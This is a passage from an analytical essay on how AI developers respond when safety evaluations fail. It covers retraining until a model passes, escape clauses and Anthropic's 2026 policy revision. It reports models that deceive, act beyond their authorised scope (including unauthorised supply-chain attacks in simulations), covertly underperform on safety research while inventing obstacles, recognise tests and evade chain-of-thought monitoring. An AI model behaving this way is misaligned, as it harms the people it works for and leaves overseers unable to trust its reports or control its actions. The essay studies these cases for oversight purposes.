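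Karnofsky's answer is Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. He expects honesty to be easier when a bad conclusion doesn't trigger an unreasonable penalty, and the earlier reasoning about tests that block nothing supports him. But a report still has to persuade somebody to act, and Williams and Freund doubt that a report of unacceptable risk would get the same reaction as a pause.

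As a middle course, a developer could match the consequence to the strength of the evidence. Activating safeguards as a precaution worked for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent partly because it didn't require a halt. A developer could apply less disruptive safeguards as soon as it could no longer show that a risk was low, and halt only on stronger evidence. It would have to decide beforehand what evidence would justify a halt, or it would face the same pressure when making that decision.

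### Telling a correction from an excuse

Some changes to thresholds are justified. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, arguing that the danger did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed other solutions. A critical outside reviewer thought this seemed right. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations in February 2026, but according to Williams and Freund, the company did not explain why in the new policy. They suggest that it may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would be a good reason, but outsiders can only guess whether it was the company's reason.

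Poorly written rules make it harder to recognise when a developer is acting in bad faith. Suppose half of all developers are honest and half are opportunists, and that opportunists find a flaw in 60% of the rules that would be burdensome to follow. If the rules are clear, honest developers find a flaw in only 10% of those rules. An observer who sees a developer reinterpret a burdensome rule should then think there is an 86% chance that the developer is an opportunist. If the rules are so unclear that honest developers find flaws in 40% of them, that chance drops to 60%. Honest developers therefore have a reason to write clear rules, since others will find it easier to believe them when they do need to correct one.

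A developer could best show that it didn't choose an interpretation to suit a result by publishing its pass marks before testing, and its reading of a disputed rule before it knows which models the rule will affect. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, a record from 2025 showing that OpenAI's staff already read the rule as requiring long-range autonomy would largely settle the question of motive. The note in the system card can't settle it, because OpenAI published the note at the same time as the model it excused. OpenAI states in its framework that it documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so it may have such a record.

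Outsiders could also check a new rule against old models. If a threshold was badly designed, the developer should be able to show which earlier results it got wrong. A change that affects only the model awaiting release deserves more suspicion. So does a change that weakens the consequences of failing if the developer doesn't explain how it will now handle the original danger.

Keeping a list of every correction, and whether it tightened or loosened a rule, would also help. If honest corrections were equally likely to do either, five in a row would all loosen rules only about 3% of the time. Karnofsky would object that the early policies were too strict, so honest corrections should mostly loosen them. That is plausible for the requirements he describes as unachievable, but harder to argue when the company had already met the requirement or could easily have met it.

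The most useful record would show disagreement inside the company. It would include the test results as the advisers first saw them, what each of them recommended, what the safeguards would have cost, and who overruled whom. The company could remove dangerous details and publish the rest a year later, when it would be less useful to rivals. The record would be good evidence of an honest correction if the advisers had called a rule flawed before they knew what expense or delay it would cause. Outsiders would have good reason to doubt the company's next interpretation if the advisers had thought the rule was clear until somebody worked out the length of the delay.

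## Retraining until the model passes

A developer that accepts that its model failed can train the model further and test it again, and often it should. If the extra training removes the fault, the test has led to a safer model. If the training removes only the sign of the fault, the model passes and the developer avoids the consequence it announced, but the danger remains. An outsider who sees only the final pass can't tell which happened.

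### How much a later pass is worth

Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each time its developer retrains it, because the extra training changes its answers without making it safer. The chance that it fails five independent attempts is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it has about a 67% chance of passing at least once. A developer that keeps retraining and retesting will probably get a pass by luck, even if nobody cheats.

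Real attempts are rarely independent. Versions built from the same model share most of what they have learned, so if one fails, the next will often fail for the same reason. If all five attempts always gave the same result, the unsafe model's chance of passing would stay at 20%. If the attempts were equally likely to all give the same result or to all be independent, the chance would be 44%.

A developer learns from each failed evaluation and trains the model to avoid the same failure, which makes later attempts easier to pass. If an unsafe model's chance of passing rose by ten percentage points with each attempt, from 20% on the first to 60% on the fifth, it would have a 93% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

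The most important factor is what the retraining changed. In the earlier example, a test flagged 240 models, 160 unsafe and 80 safe. Suppose the developers retrain all of them and test each one again. As before, safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 20%, unless retraining improves an unsafe model's performance on the test.

| What retraining does to the 160 unsafe models | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass |
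|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 32 | 31% |
| Fixes half | 144 | 16 | 10% |
| Fixes half and teaches the rest to pass 80% of the time | 144 | 64 | 31% |
| Fixes none and teaches them all to pass 80% of the time | 72 | 128 | 64% |

Only 5.3% of the models that passed the first time were unsafe. Even when retraining fixes half of the unsafe models, a later pass is weaker evidence of safety than a first-time pass. In the last row, outsiders learn almost nothing from the second test, since 67% of the models were unsafe before retraining.

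### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking the user for permission. Sometimes it used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

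The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while also getting it to push through obstacles. A model trained to be persistent may well treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. That would explain the scope problem, but Jain described only a trade-off, and OpenAI still had to investigate the cause.

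OpenAI kept the base model, the product of the long first stage of training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes a plan to build later GPT-6 models on it, look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that OpenAI said the decision was separate from its pause in training that month.

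On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably built on the same base model, given the plan. To judge the retraining, readers would want both models' scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. But the headline results in OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the model released in September. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This comparison can't show how much GPT-6.2 differed from GPT-6.1, or whether OpenAI reran the failed tests.

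Leaving out known obstacles is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 even though it was worse than GPT-6 on this measure of honest reporting. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI's standard for release may also have allowed for some decline, but nobody can check that without knowing what the standard was.

GPT-6 Astra is also a poor standard for staying within scope. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated security exercises, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, it completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission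 first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", a claim quoted by the AI publication Transformer. Both the claim and AISI's finding could be true, since a model can improve on most tests and get worse on one kind of task. But if GPT-6.2 were only as good as GPT-6 at staying within scope, it might still attack systems without permission. Running AISI's simulations on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 would be a much better check on the retraining than a general statement that the new model resembles GPT-6.

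Outside groups did test GPT-6.2 for dangerous capabilities. AISI had it try to take over a well-defended simulated company network. Both GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 succeeded in every completed run, but GPT-6.2 took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no security team to respond. These results measure skill, so they can't show whether the retrained model was more honest or more careful about permission. That question is now more urgent, because a model that exceeds its authority as often as before is more dangerous if it attacks almost three times as fast.

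The model's performance on ordinary work is weak evidence of what the retraining changed. If OpenAI had fixed the scope problem just by making the model give up sooner, the model would probably have done worse on long tasks. But *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. OpenAI may have made the model both persistent and careful, or the model may have kept much of the persistence that made GPT-6.1 hard to control.

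### When the model recognises the test

Retraining can improve a model's test results without changing how it behaves outside tests. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 10% of tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, testers see it misbehave in 5% of them. If retraining raises recognition to 90%, they see it misbehave in 1%. The developer would think it had removed four-fifths of the problem, but the model would still exceed its permissions in 10% of users' tasks.

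A model can learn to recognize tests by accident, and Anthropic found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In one set of tests, the model said it was being tested or refused to continue about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models did. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic then examined the model's internal activity and found that patterns associated with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. These patterns also appeared when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

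Anthropic's researchers then suppressed some of these patterns while the model was running. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic doubted that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suspected that noticing a test reminded the model of its principles. But for someone relying on the result, the model's motive matters less than whether it will behave as well without that reminder.

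Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which Transformer had already called remarkably aware of being evaluated. This makes GPT-6.2's good results harder to interpret than the same results from GPT-6 would have been. Counting how often a model mentions a test probably understates the problem. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

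A fall in these signs would not be very reassuring either. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 at evading such monitoring. If a developer saw fewer suspicious thoughts after retraining, the model might still be having them without writing them down.

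Models that recognize they are being tested may also distort the results of dangerous-capability tests. On OpenAI's high-level biology tests, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than GPT-6. Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements, while SecureBio, another outside group, found some improvements and some declines. thezvi suspects that the model noticed OpenAI's tests and held back, but OpenAI's and Sequitur's tests may have measured different skills. Training the model to try its hardest and then repeating both sets of tests would help distinguish these explanations.

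### Keeping some tests out of training

The most obvious remedy is to test a retrained model on tasks that played no part in its training, known as held-out tests. OpenAI clarified in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. This is useful because a model can't have learned to pass a particular test that didn't exist during its training. But once a developer uses the result to decide how to retrain the model, the test is no longer held out for the next version. A developer that expects to retrain three times therefore needs at least four sets of tasks, including one for the original model.

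New tasks don't help much if the model can still tell they are tests. AISI based its simulations on real incidents, which makes them harder to dismiss as artificial, but said their main limitation was the model's awareness of the simulation. It also warned that tests based on past incidents can miss new kinds of failure.

Even a clean result on realistic new tasks leaves some doubt. A model that misbehaves in 3% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 100 of them without a failure. If customers then gave it a million similar tasks, it would misbehave in about 30,000. OpenAI similarly cautioned in the GPT-6 card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A retrained model should therefore face a larger test than the one it failed, especially if the original fault was rare.

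### Limiting and counting the attempts

A regulator or the developer could limit the number of attempts. With two attempts instead of five, the unsafe model in the first example would pass 36% of the time, down from 67%. They could also make each attempt harder by requiring the model to pass two independent tests. The unsafe model's chance of passing any one attempt would then fall to 4%, and its chance of passing at least one of five attempts to about 18%. But safe models would also fail more often. A safe model that passes each test 90% of the time would pass both only 81% of the time.

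Defining an attempt is hard. A developer could test a model informally until fairly sure it would pass, then run the official test once. The developer could also rename the retrained model. If GPT-6.2 Astra was built on the base model of GPT-6.1, a rule that counted attempts by version number would treat its test as a first attempt. A sensible rule would count attempts by base model and include every test whose result the developer used to decide on further training.

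A strict limit on attempts may also backfire. A developer that fails its last permitted attempt may have to abandon a very expensive base model, even if it has found a real fix, so it would have a strong incentive to argue that the last test didn't count. Raising the standard after each failure seems better, because a developer could still pass with a real fix but would be less likely to pass by luck.

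Disclosing every failed run would let outsiders judge how much to trust a pass. Suppose again that 20% of models are unsafe and retraining changes nothing. A model that passes on its first attempt has a 5.3% chance of being unsafe, compared with 31% if it passes on its second and 78% if it passes on its third. Outsiders couldn't distinguish these cases if the developer announced only that the model had passed.

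These figures underrate a developer that has repaired its model, so publishing the number of attempts isn't enough. The developer would also need to publish the score from each run, what it changed between runs, and whether it used the same test each time. Otherwise a careful company that tests often would look worse than one that tests once and gets lucky. However, disclosure would give developers a reason to stop testing early, unless they had already promised a minimum amount of testing.

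OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-6.1 than it would have by quietly replacing the model. The public knows that GPT-6.1 failed, roughly how it failed, and that OpenAI tried again. A table of the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the honesty and scope tests would tell the public much more, and would be of little help to an attacker.

### Explaining the fault

A developer should also have to explain why its model failed. Another fault in GPT-6 Astra shows how this could work. In late August, OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model was quietly doing poor work on safety research. It added needless steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

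The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist for the safety tasks and about 16% for the capabilities tasks. Telling it to be careful made the gap 50% larger. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought the model might find the safety tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly.

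OpenAI linked the behaviour to its safety training, which may have accidentally rewarded the model for quietly avoiding controversial work. It also found an automated grader that scored hidden refusals higher than open ones, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. Others can test this explanation. If the grader was a cause, correcting it and retraining the model should produce fewer hidden refusals and more open ones, including on tasks outside the retraining. If the hidden refusals disappeared only on the coding test that had exposed them, the explanation would probably be wrong or incomplete.

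Without an explanation for the failure, a developer may just train against the behavior it can see. Williams warned that misalignment might get harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms. In this case, a model penalized for openly refusing safety research could have learned to do the research badly instead, and a test that counted only open refusals would have shown an improvement.

OpenAI could test whether training against laziness caused GPT-6.1's misbehavior. It could train two versions from the same base model, one with the rewards for persistence and one without, and compare how often each exceeded its permissions or misreported its work. If the versions behaved alike, the company would have to look for another cause. If only the version rewarded for persistence misbehaved, OpenAI would know which part of the training to change, and outsiders would have good reason to believe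 that the next pass was more than luck.

Developers can't always find the cause of a fault, and a rule that required complete certainty might keep a repaired model off the market indefinitely. A more reasonable rule would require an explanation that correctly predicts the results of new tests, or tighter restrictions on the model if the developer has no such explanation. Rewarding the right behaviour until the failures stop would not meet that standard, since the model may have learned to behave well only in the situations its testers check.

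## Releasing or using the model anyway

A developer can also accept that its model failed and go ahead without the safeguards its rules require. The rules of three leading developers allow this in some circumstances, usually through an escape clause that lets the developer relax its commitments if a rival lacks equivalent safeguards. A developer can instead delete the commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause, or keep the model from the public but let its own staff use it.

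### What the escape clauses require

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) offered developers sample wording for an escape clause. METR worried that careful developers would slow down while careless ones went ahead at full speed, which might leave everyone less safe. But a developer using the clause would have to admit that its own AI posed an immediate catastrophic risk, and would still have to test its models rigorously. Developers' own escape clauses have mostly required less than this.

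| | When the developer may relax its rules | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's model wording, 2023 | Rivals' progress poses an unacceptable risk, and the developer has tried everything else, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Tell staff, the board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe; work with governments on limits for everyone |
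| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Consult governments and make its case public as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own; invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |
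| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | No separate requirement |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and relaxing the rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk | Confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's |

Anthropic reversed its reasoning in about a year. In a footnote to its first policy, it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". In a clause of the second version, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic argued that it might lower its own safeguards if a rival was already creating a serious risk, because it would add only a little to that risk.

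The argument that releasing one more unsafe model adds little risk can be true for each company and still lead all of them to a bad result. Suppose the first unsafe model creates a 2% chance of a disaster and each further one adds half a percentage point. Four more developers could each truthfully say they added little risk, but together they would double it to 4%.

Anthropic could also invoke its 2024 clause based on a forecast, since a rival only had to be about to pass the threshold. Two developers with such a clause could each relax their safeguards because they expected the other to do so. OpenAI's clause is harder to abuse because the rival must have acted first, but it may also be hard to use honestly. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company can learn very little about its rivals' safeguards, or about the models they use only internally.

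An escape clause works best when using it costs a developer something, but no more than breaking its promise would. In the earlier example with a rival six months behind, complying cost the developer $400 million. The fine and the loss of staff and trust also came to $400 million. If citing the clause spared the developer those penalties, releasing the model would cost it only its $200 million share of the expected harm, so it would release. To prevent this, using the clause has to cost at least $200 million. METR's wording might achieve that, since a company that publicly calls its own work unsafe will probably lose customers. But if using the clause cost more than $400 million, a developer with a rival three weeks behind would do better to break its promise without citing the clause.

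No leading developer appears to have used its clause. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, so the lack of one is some evidence that OpenAI hasn't used it. The lack of an announcement from Google DeepMind is weaker evidence because its clause doesn't require one.

Anthropic rewrote its policy before it needed to use the clause. Some people had expected that using the clause would usefully alarm the public. Karnofsky expected that nobody would do anything, and that other developers would conclude they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient. He also thought it would be dysfunctional to give staff two incompatible plans, one based on achievable goals and the other on whatever would make the risk very low.

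### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, describe the main change as a different starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals did less. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Version 3.0 did not weaken any protection already in place.

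The strongest security measures, meant to stop governments from stealing the model's weights, became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals it does not treat as hard commitments. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it still makes regardless of what its rivals do.

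Part of the old escape clause remains as a reporting requirement. According to Karnofsky, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, its Risk Report has to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful developers and would not persuade governments to act. It also argues that a promise too damaging to keep distorts the company's judgment of risk. It concludes that describing the risk openly is better than promising to stop.

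### Would a lone pause help careless developers?

Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic would probably help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. Anthropic would fall behind and, in its view, lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. He also argues that the pause could be very long, citing a study by the research organisation RAND which found that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

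How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts and how much less careful the rival is. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 3% if Anthropic builds a powerful system first and 5% if a rival does, and the rival has a 40% chance of being first. The overall risk is then 3.8%. Suppose also that a pause would let Anthropic cut its 3% risk to 1%. The overall risk would fall to 3% if a short pause raised the rival's chance of being first to 50%, but would rise to 4.6% if a long pause raised that chance to 90%.

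The premise is therefore a much stronger argument against a pause of several years than against one of a few weeks. Karnofsky's main examples are requirements that would have taken years to meet. They are a good reason to change those requirements, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause over requirements the company could meet quickly.

A commenter on his essay objected that a cautious developer may stop being cautious if it goes as fast as it can to keep up with a careless one. In the example, if both companies carried a 3% risk, Anthropic would not increase the risk by letting the rival go first. The argument for staying in the race depends on Anthropic remaining safer than its rivals, which competition makes harder.

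Another commenter argued that Karnofsky was judging the pause too late. A commitment is supposed to influence rivals before anyone has to carry it out, much as a threat of nuclear retaliation is supposed to prevent the first attack. Carrying out the commitment may look pointless afterwards, but the commitment might have prevented the situation if everyone had believed it. This is right in principle, but it is doubtful that a promise by Anthropic to stop would have slowed its rivals, because a pause, unlike retaliation, would mostly have helped the companies it was meant to influence.

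Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has written a private document about when one would be right, but does not trust himself to turn it into firm rules because the decision depends so heavily on the politics and evidence at the time. He also does not think the race is inevitable. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one commenter criticised the discussion for overlooking the financial interests involved. This does not make his reasoning wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully.

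### Would governments respond?

Anthropic would give up a lot by pausing, so a pause might convince people that the company believed its warnings. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have encouraged governments to address the AI race.

Karnofsky expects the opposite in the current political climate, at least while the evidence is in the grey zone. He adds that a company asking for a slowdown is more persuasive while it is winning, because nobody can accuse it of wanting to hold back competitors it can't beat. A pause would gradually use up that advantage.

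The forum user aysja replied that uncertainty makes the situation more dangerous. If nobody can measure the risk well enough to convince governments, Anthropic can't know that going ahead is safe either. In aysja's view, the company responded to worse conditions by becoming more reckless. Karnofsky disagrees that a stricter commitment is always less reckless, and thinks the new policy puts Anthropic in a better position to reduce risk worldwide.

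Other critics questioned whether Anthropic should treat the political climate as fixed. I.M.J. McInnis, another commenter, wanted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to say that a pause was possible and desirable and to ask the world to work towards one. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if the real problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone, and that its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning requires.

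A defender of Anthropic replied that the company had supported regulation, funded political groups that favoured it, piloted outside audits and opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. Another commenter answered that none of this would force Anthropic to make a sacrifice. Karnofsky thinks "We can't leave this up to the companies" is mostly true, and hopes regulators will draw that conclusion from the new policy. They could also conclude that the companies' recommendations are just talk. He accepts that both interpretations are partly right.

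Nobody can test these predictions unless a leading company pauses for a long time, and governments' reactions would depend on what else was happening. But Anthropic could have campaigned much harder for binding rules without stopping its own work. So the difficulty of persuading governments to act is a better argument against pausing alone than against the kind of public campaign McInnis wanted.

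### Replacing a promise with a report

Karnofsky's claim that the old promise to pause distorted Anthropic's assessment of its models also drew an objection from aysja, who argued that people should doubt the company's ability to govern itself if the prospect of a pause put that much pressure on its judgment. Dropping the promise removes one source of pressure, but a finding of high risk could still alarm customers, regulators and investors. Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and that people often feel pressure to avoid admitting mistakes even in well-run organisations.

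Anthropic could also have dealt with the pressure by keeping the consequence and letting somebody else judge the risk. Karnofsky supports outside review, but Anthropic has promised it only in limited cases. He worries that an unreasonable reviewer could damage the company, which would struggle to respond without revealing secrets. Reviewers without ties to Anthropic are also hard to find, because many of its employees share social circles with AI safety researchers and may donate to their organisations. These are good reasons to start with trials, but less convincing reasons for Anthropic to judge itself in the meantime, since its employees have even closer ties to the company than outside reviewers do.

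Williams and Freund defend the final step by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it added little to the risk even when that wasn't true. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and offered more information about its models. They prefer the third, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

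Anthropic could instead have promised a pause of limited length, such as one month, while it told governments what it had found and worked on safeguards. In the earlier example, this would have captured most of the benefit of a short pause without the danger of a long one. Williams and Freund also suggest smaller promises the company could have made without waiting for rivals, such as to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals or to get board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. Karnofsky would probably reply that any firm rule may turn out to be a mistake, but a mistaken short pause would do fairly little harm.

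thezvi, who criticized the change, wrote that breaking the commitment officially and in advance showed more integrity than breaking it silently later or changing the policy just before a release. But he doubts that a list of goals will make the company work as hard as the prospect of having to stop would.

Chris Painter of METR, quoted in the same post, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold was supposed to cause an obvious interruption. A series of reports might instead describe slightly more danger each time, without any single report giving anyone a reason to stop. Anthropic could reduce this problem by stating in each report what level of risk would change its decision next time.

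Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and leave out the new reports. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost if rivals gave up promises to pause, because he does not believe such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly. OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in August 2026 is a small piece of evidence against him, but the halt was short, and OpenAI was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face.

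### Was the promise ever unconditional?

Anthropic's first policy committed the company, in bold type, to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet its safety requirements. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, later told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment they could not back out of later. Some also said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. Habryka had thought this level of security was unachievable and had expected Anthropic to change the requirement before it applied.

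However, the first policy stated that its rules would evolve and contained the emergency exception, while the second contained the broader escape clause. Karnofsky had written about such clauses before he joined Anthropic, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky was consistent. Hubinger now says he was describing what the policy required, not promising that it would stay the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn.

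Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages but reserves the right to change its privacy policy. If it changed the policy and then shared the messages, users would feel betrayed even though it had followed its own terms. The comparison is fair about the impression Anthropic gave but less fair about the policy change, because the company announced the new policy before releasing any model that it said the old one would have blocked.

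Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by thezvi, gave perhaps the most balanced account. No version of the policy defined a "commitment" or said what would happen if the company broke one. But he thought much of the first policy, and many employees' comments in 2023 and 2024, had made the promise seem far more binding than it was. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism. Karnofsky also held Anthropic responsible for the impression, though he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who relied on it.

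The escape clause shows that the promise was always conditional, but it does not justify the change Anthropic made. The clause applied if a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Under the new policy, as thezvi points out, Anthropic is willing to reach a threshold first. Anthropic made the change by using its power to rewrite the policy, which it had also reserved in the earlier versions.

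In February 2025, Karnofsky began pushing Anthropic to drop its public commitment. Three months later, the company repeated the commitment in a new version of its policy. Anthropic had not yet decided to drop it, and Karnofsky says the change took long and difficult work. But outsiders deciding how far to rely on the commitment would have wanted to know that a senior adviser was trying to remove it.

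Habryka thought that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy and that people should still hold it accountable for breaking a promise. These views are consistent, as the earlier comparison of D and R shows. A promise restrains a company only if the company would lose something by breaking it, even when it has good arguments for doing so. Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a loosened commitment is bad. If everyone did that, a company that could produce a plausible argument would lose very little by breaking its word.

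Anthropic's critics can penalize it for breaking a promise only by trusting its next one less. thezvi has already started to do so, and says the company should describe its new plans as intentions. He has also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time when doing so significantly harms its own interests.

### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that blocks only public release would let a developer use a dangerous model for its own research. Such a rule may be enough when the main danger is that a customer will use the model to make a weapon. It helps much less if the model itself might misbehave. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so a ban on releasing it would not have prevented the attack.

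Early policies covered internal use of a model as well as its release. METR argued that a developer should not deploy a model, even internally, if it could not stop the model from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic's first policy applied its deployment safeguards to both internal and external use, and also covered the risk that a model might escape while staff were using it. The May 2025 version still counted employees among the users the safeguards had to cover.

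The other developers' rules are less uniform across development and release. OpenAI's general requirement for safeguards covers development only for Critical models, and Google DeepMind's main requirement applies before external release.

Anthropic's new policy requires more disclosure about internal use. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The policy also adds a category for "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with access to sensitive systems could manipulate how the company trains or deploys its successors. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer reports on internal models and its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. However, Anthropic decides which internal models are risky enough to include. The reports also come out only every three to six months,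 so staff could use a model for much of that time before outsiders learned about it.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside their laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. The report drew on interviews with more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. According to a summary by the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the companies' next models were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control in internal tests. Employees said that some might never be released to the public.

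Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had decided to do either for the whole next generation. OpenAI told Axios that its safety requirements could delay releases. Anthropic said it had delayed a stage of pretraining, the long first part of training, to improve security. It also said keeping a system inside the company did not eliminate the risks. Two days before the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them.

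A developer loses less by keeping a model for internal use than by abandoning it, because it gives up sales but can still use the model in its research. That research may be very valuable. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of a research version of Claude, and that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib said they had verified it. A developer with such a model has a strong reason to keep using it even if the model isn't safe to release.

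Using the model only internally makes a promise not to release a dangerous model easier to believe, since D is smaller, but the promise also achieves less. If the model speeds up the company's research, it may help build an even more capable successor before anyone has learned to control the first one. Thieves may still steal its weights, and the model may still act against its developer's wishes. Outsiders also have no product to test, so they are less likely to notice if the company breaks its own rules.

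Stopping further training would slow the development of new dangers, but it would not make existing models safe to use. A developer that keeps a failed model for research would still need to limit what the model can access, monitor what it does and set a rule for when staff must switch it off. The developer would need to do this before staff start using the model, because it can do harm on the first day.

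## Delays and restrictions that developers imposed on themselves

In 2026 several developers held back finished models, stopped training or moved staff from products to security. These cases are the strongest evidence that a bad evaluation result can have consequences for a developer, but only a few of them followed such a result. Most followed an incident in which a model broke out of a test or entered somebody else's systems.

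### A model for selected partners

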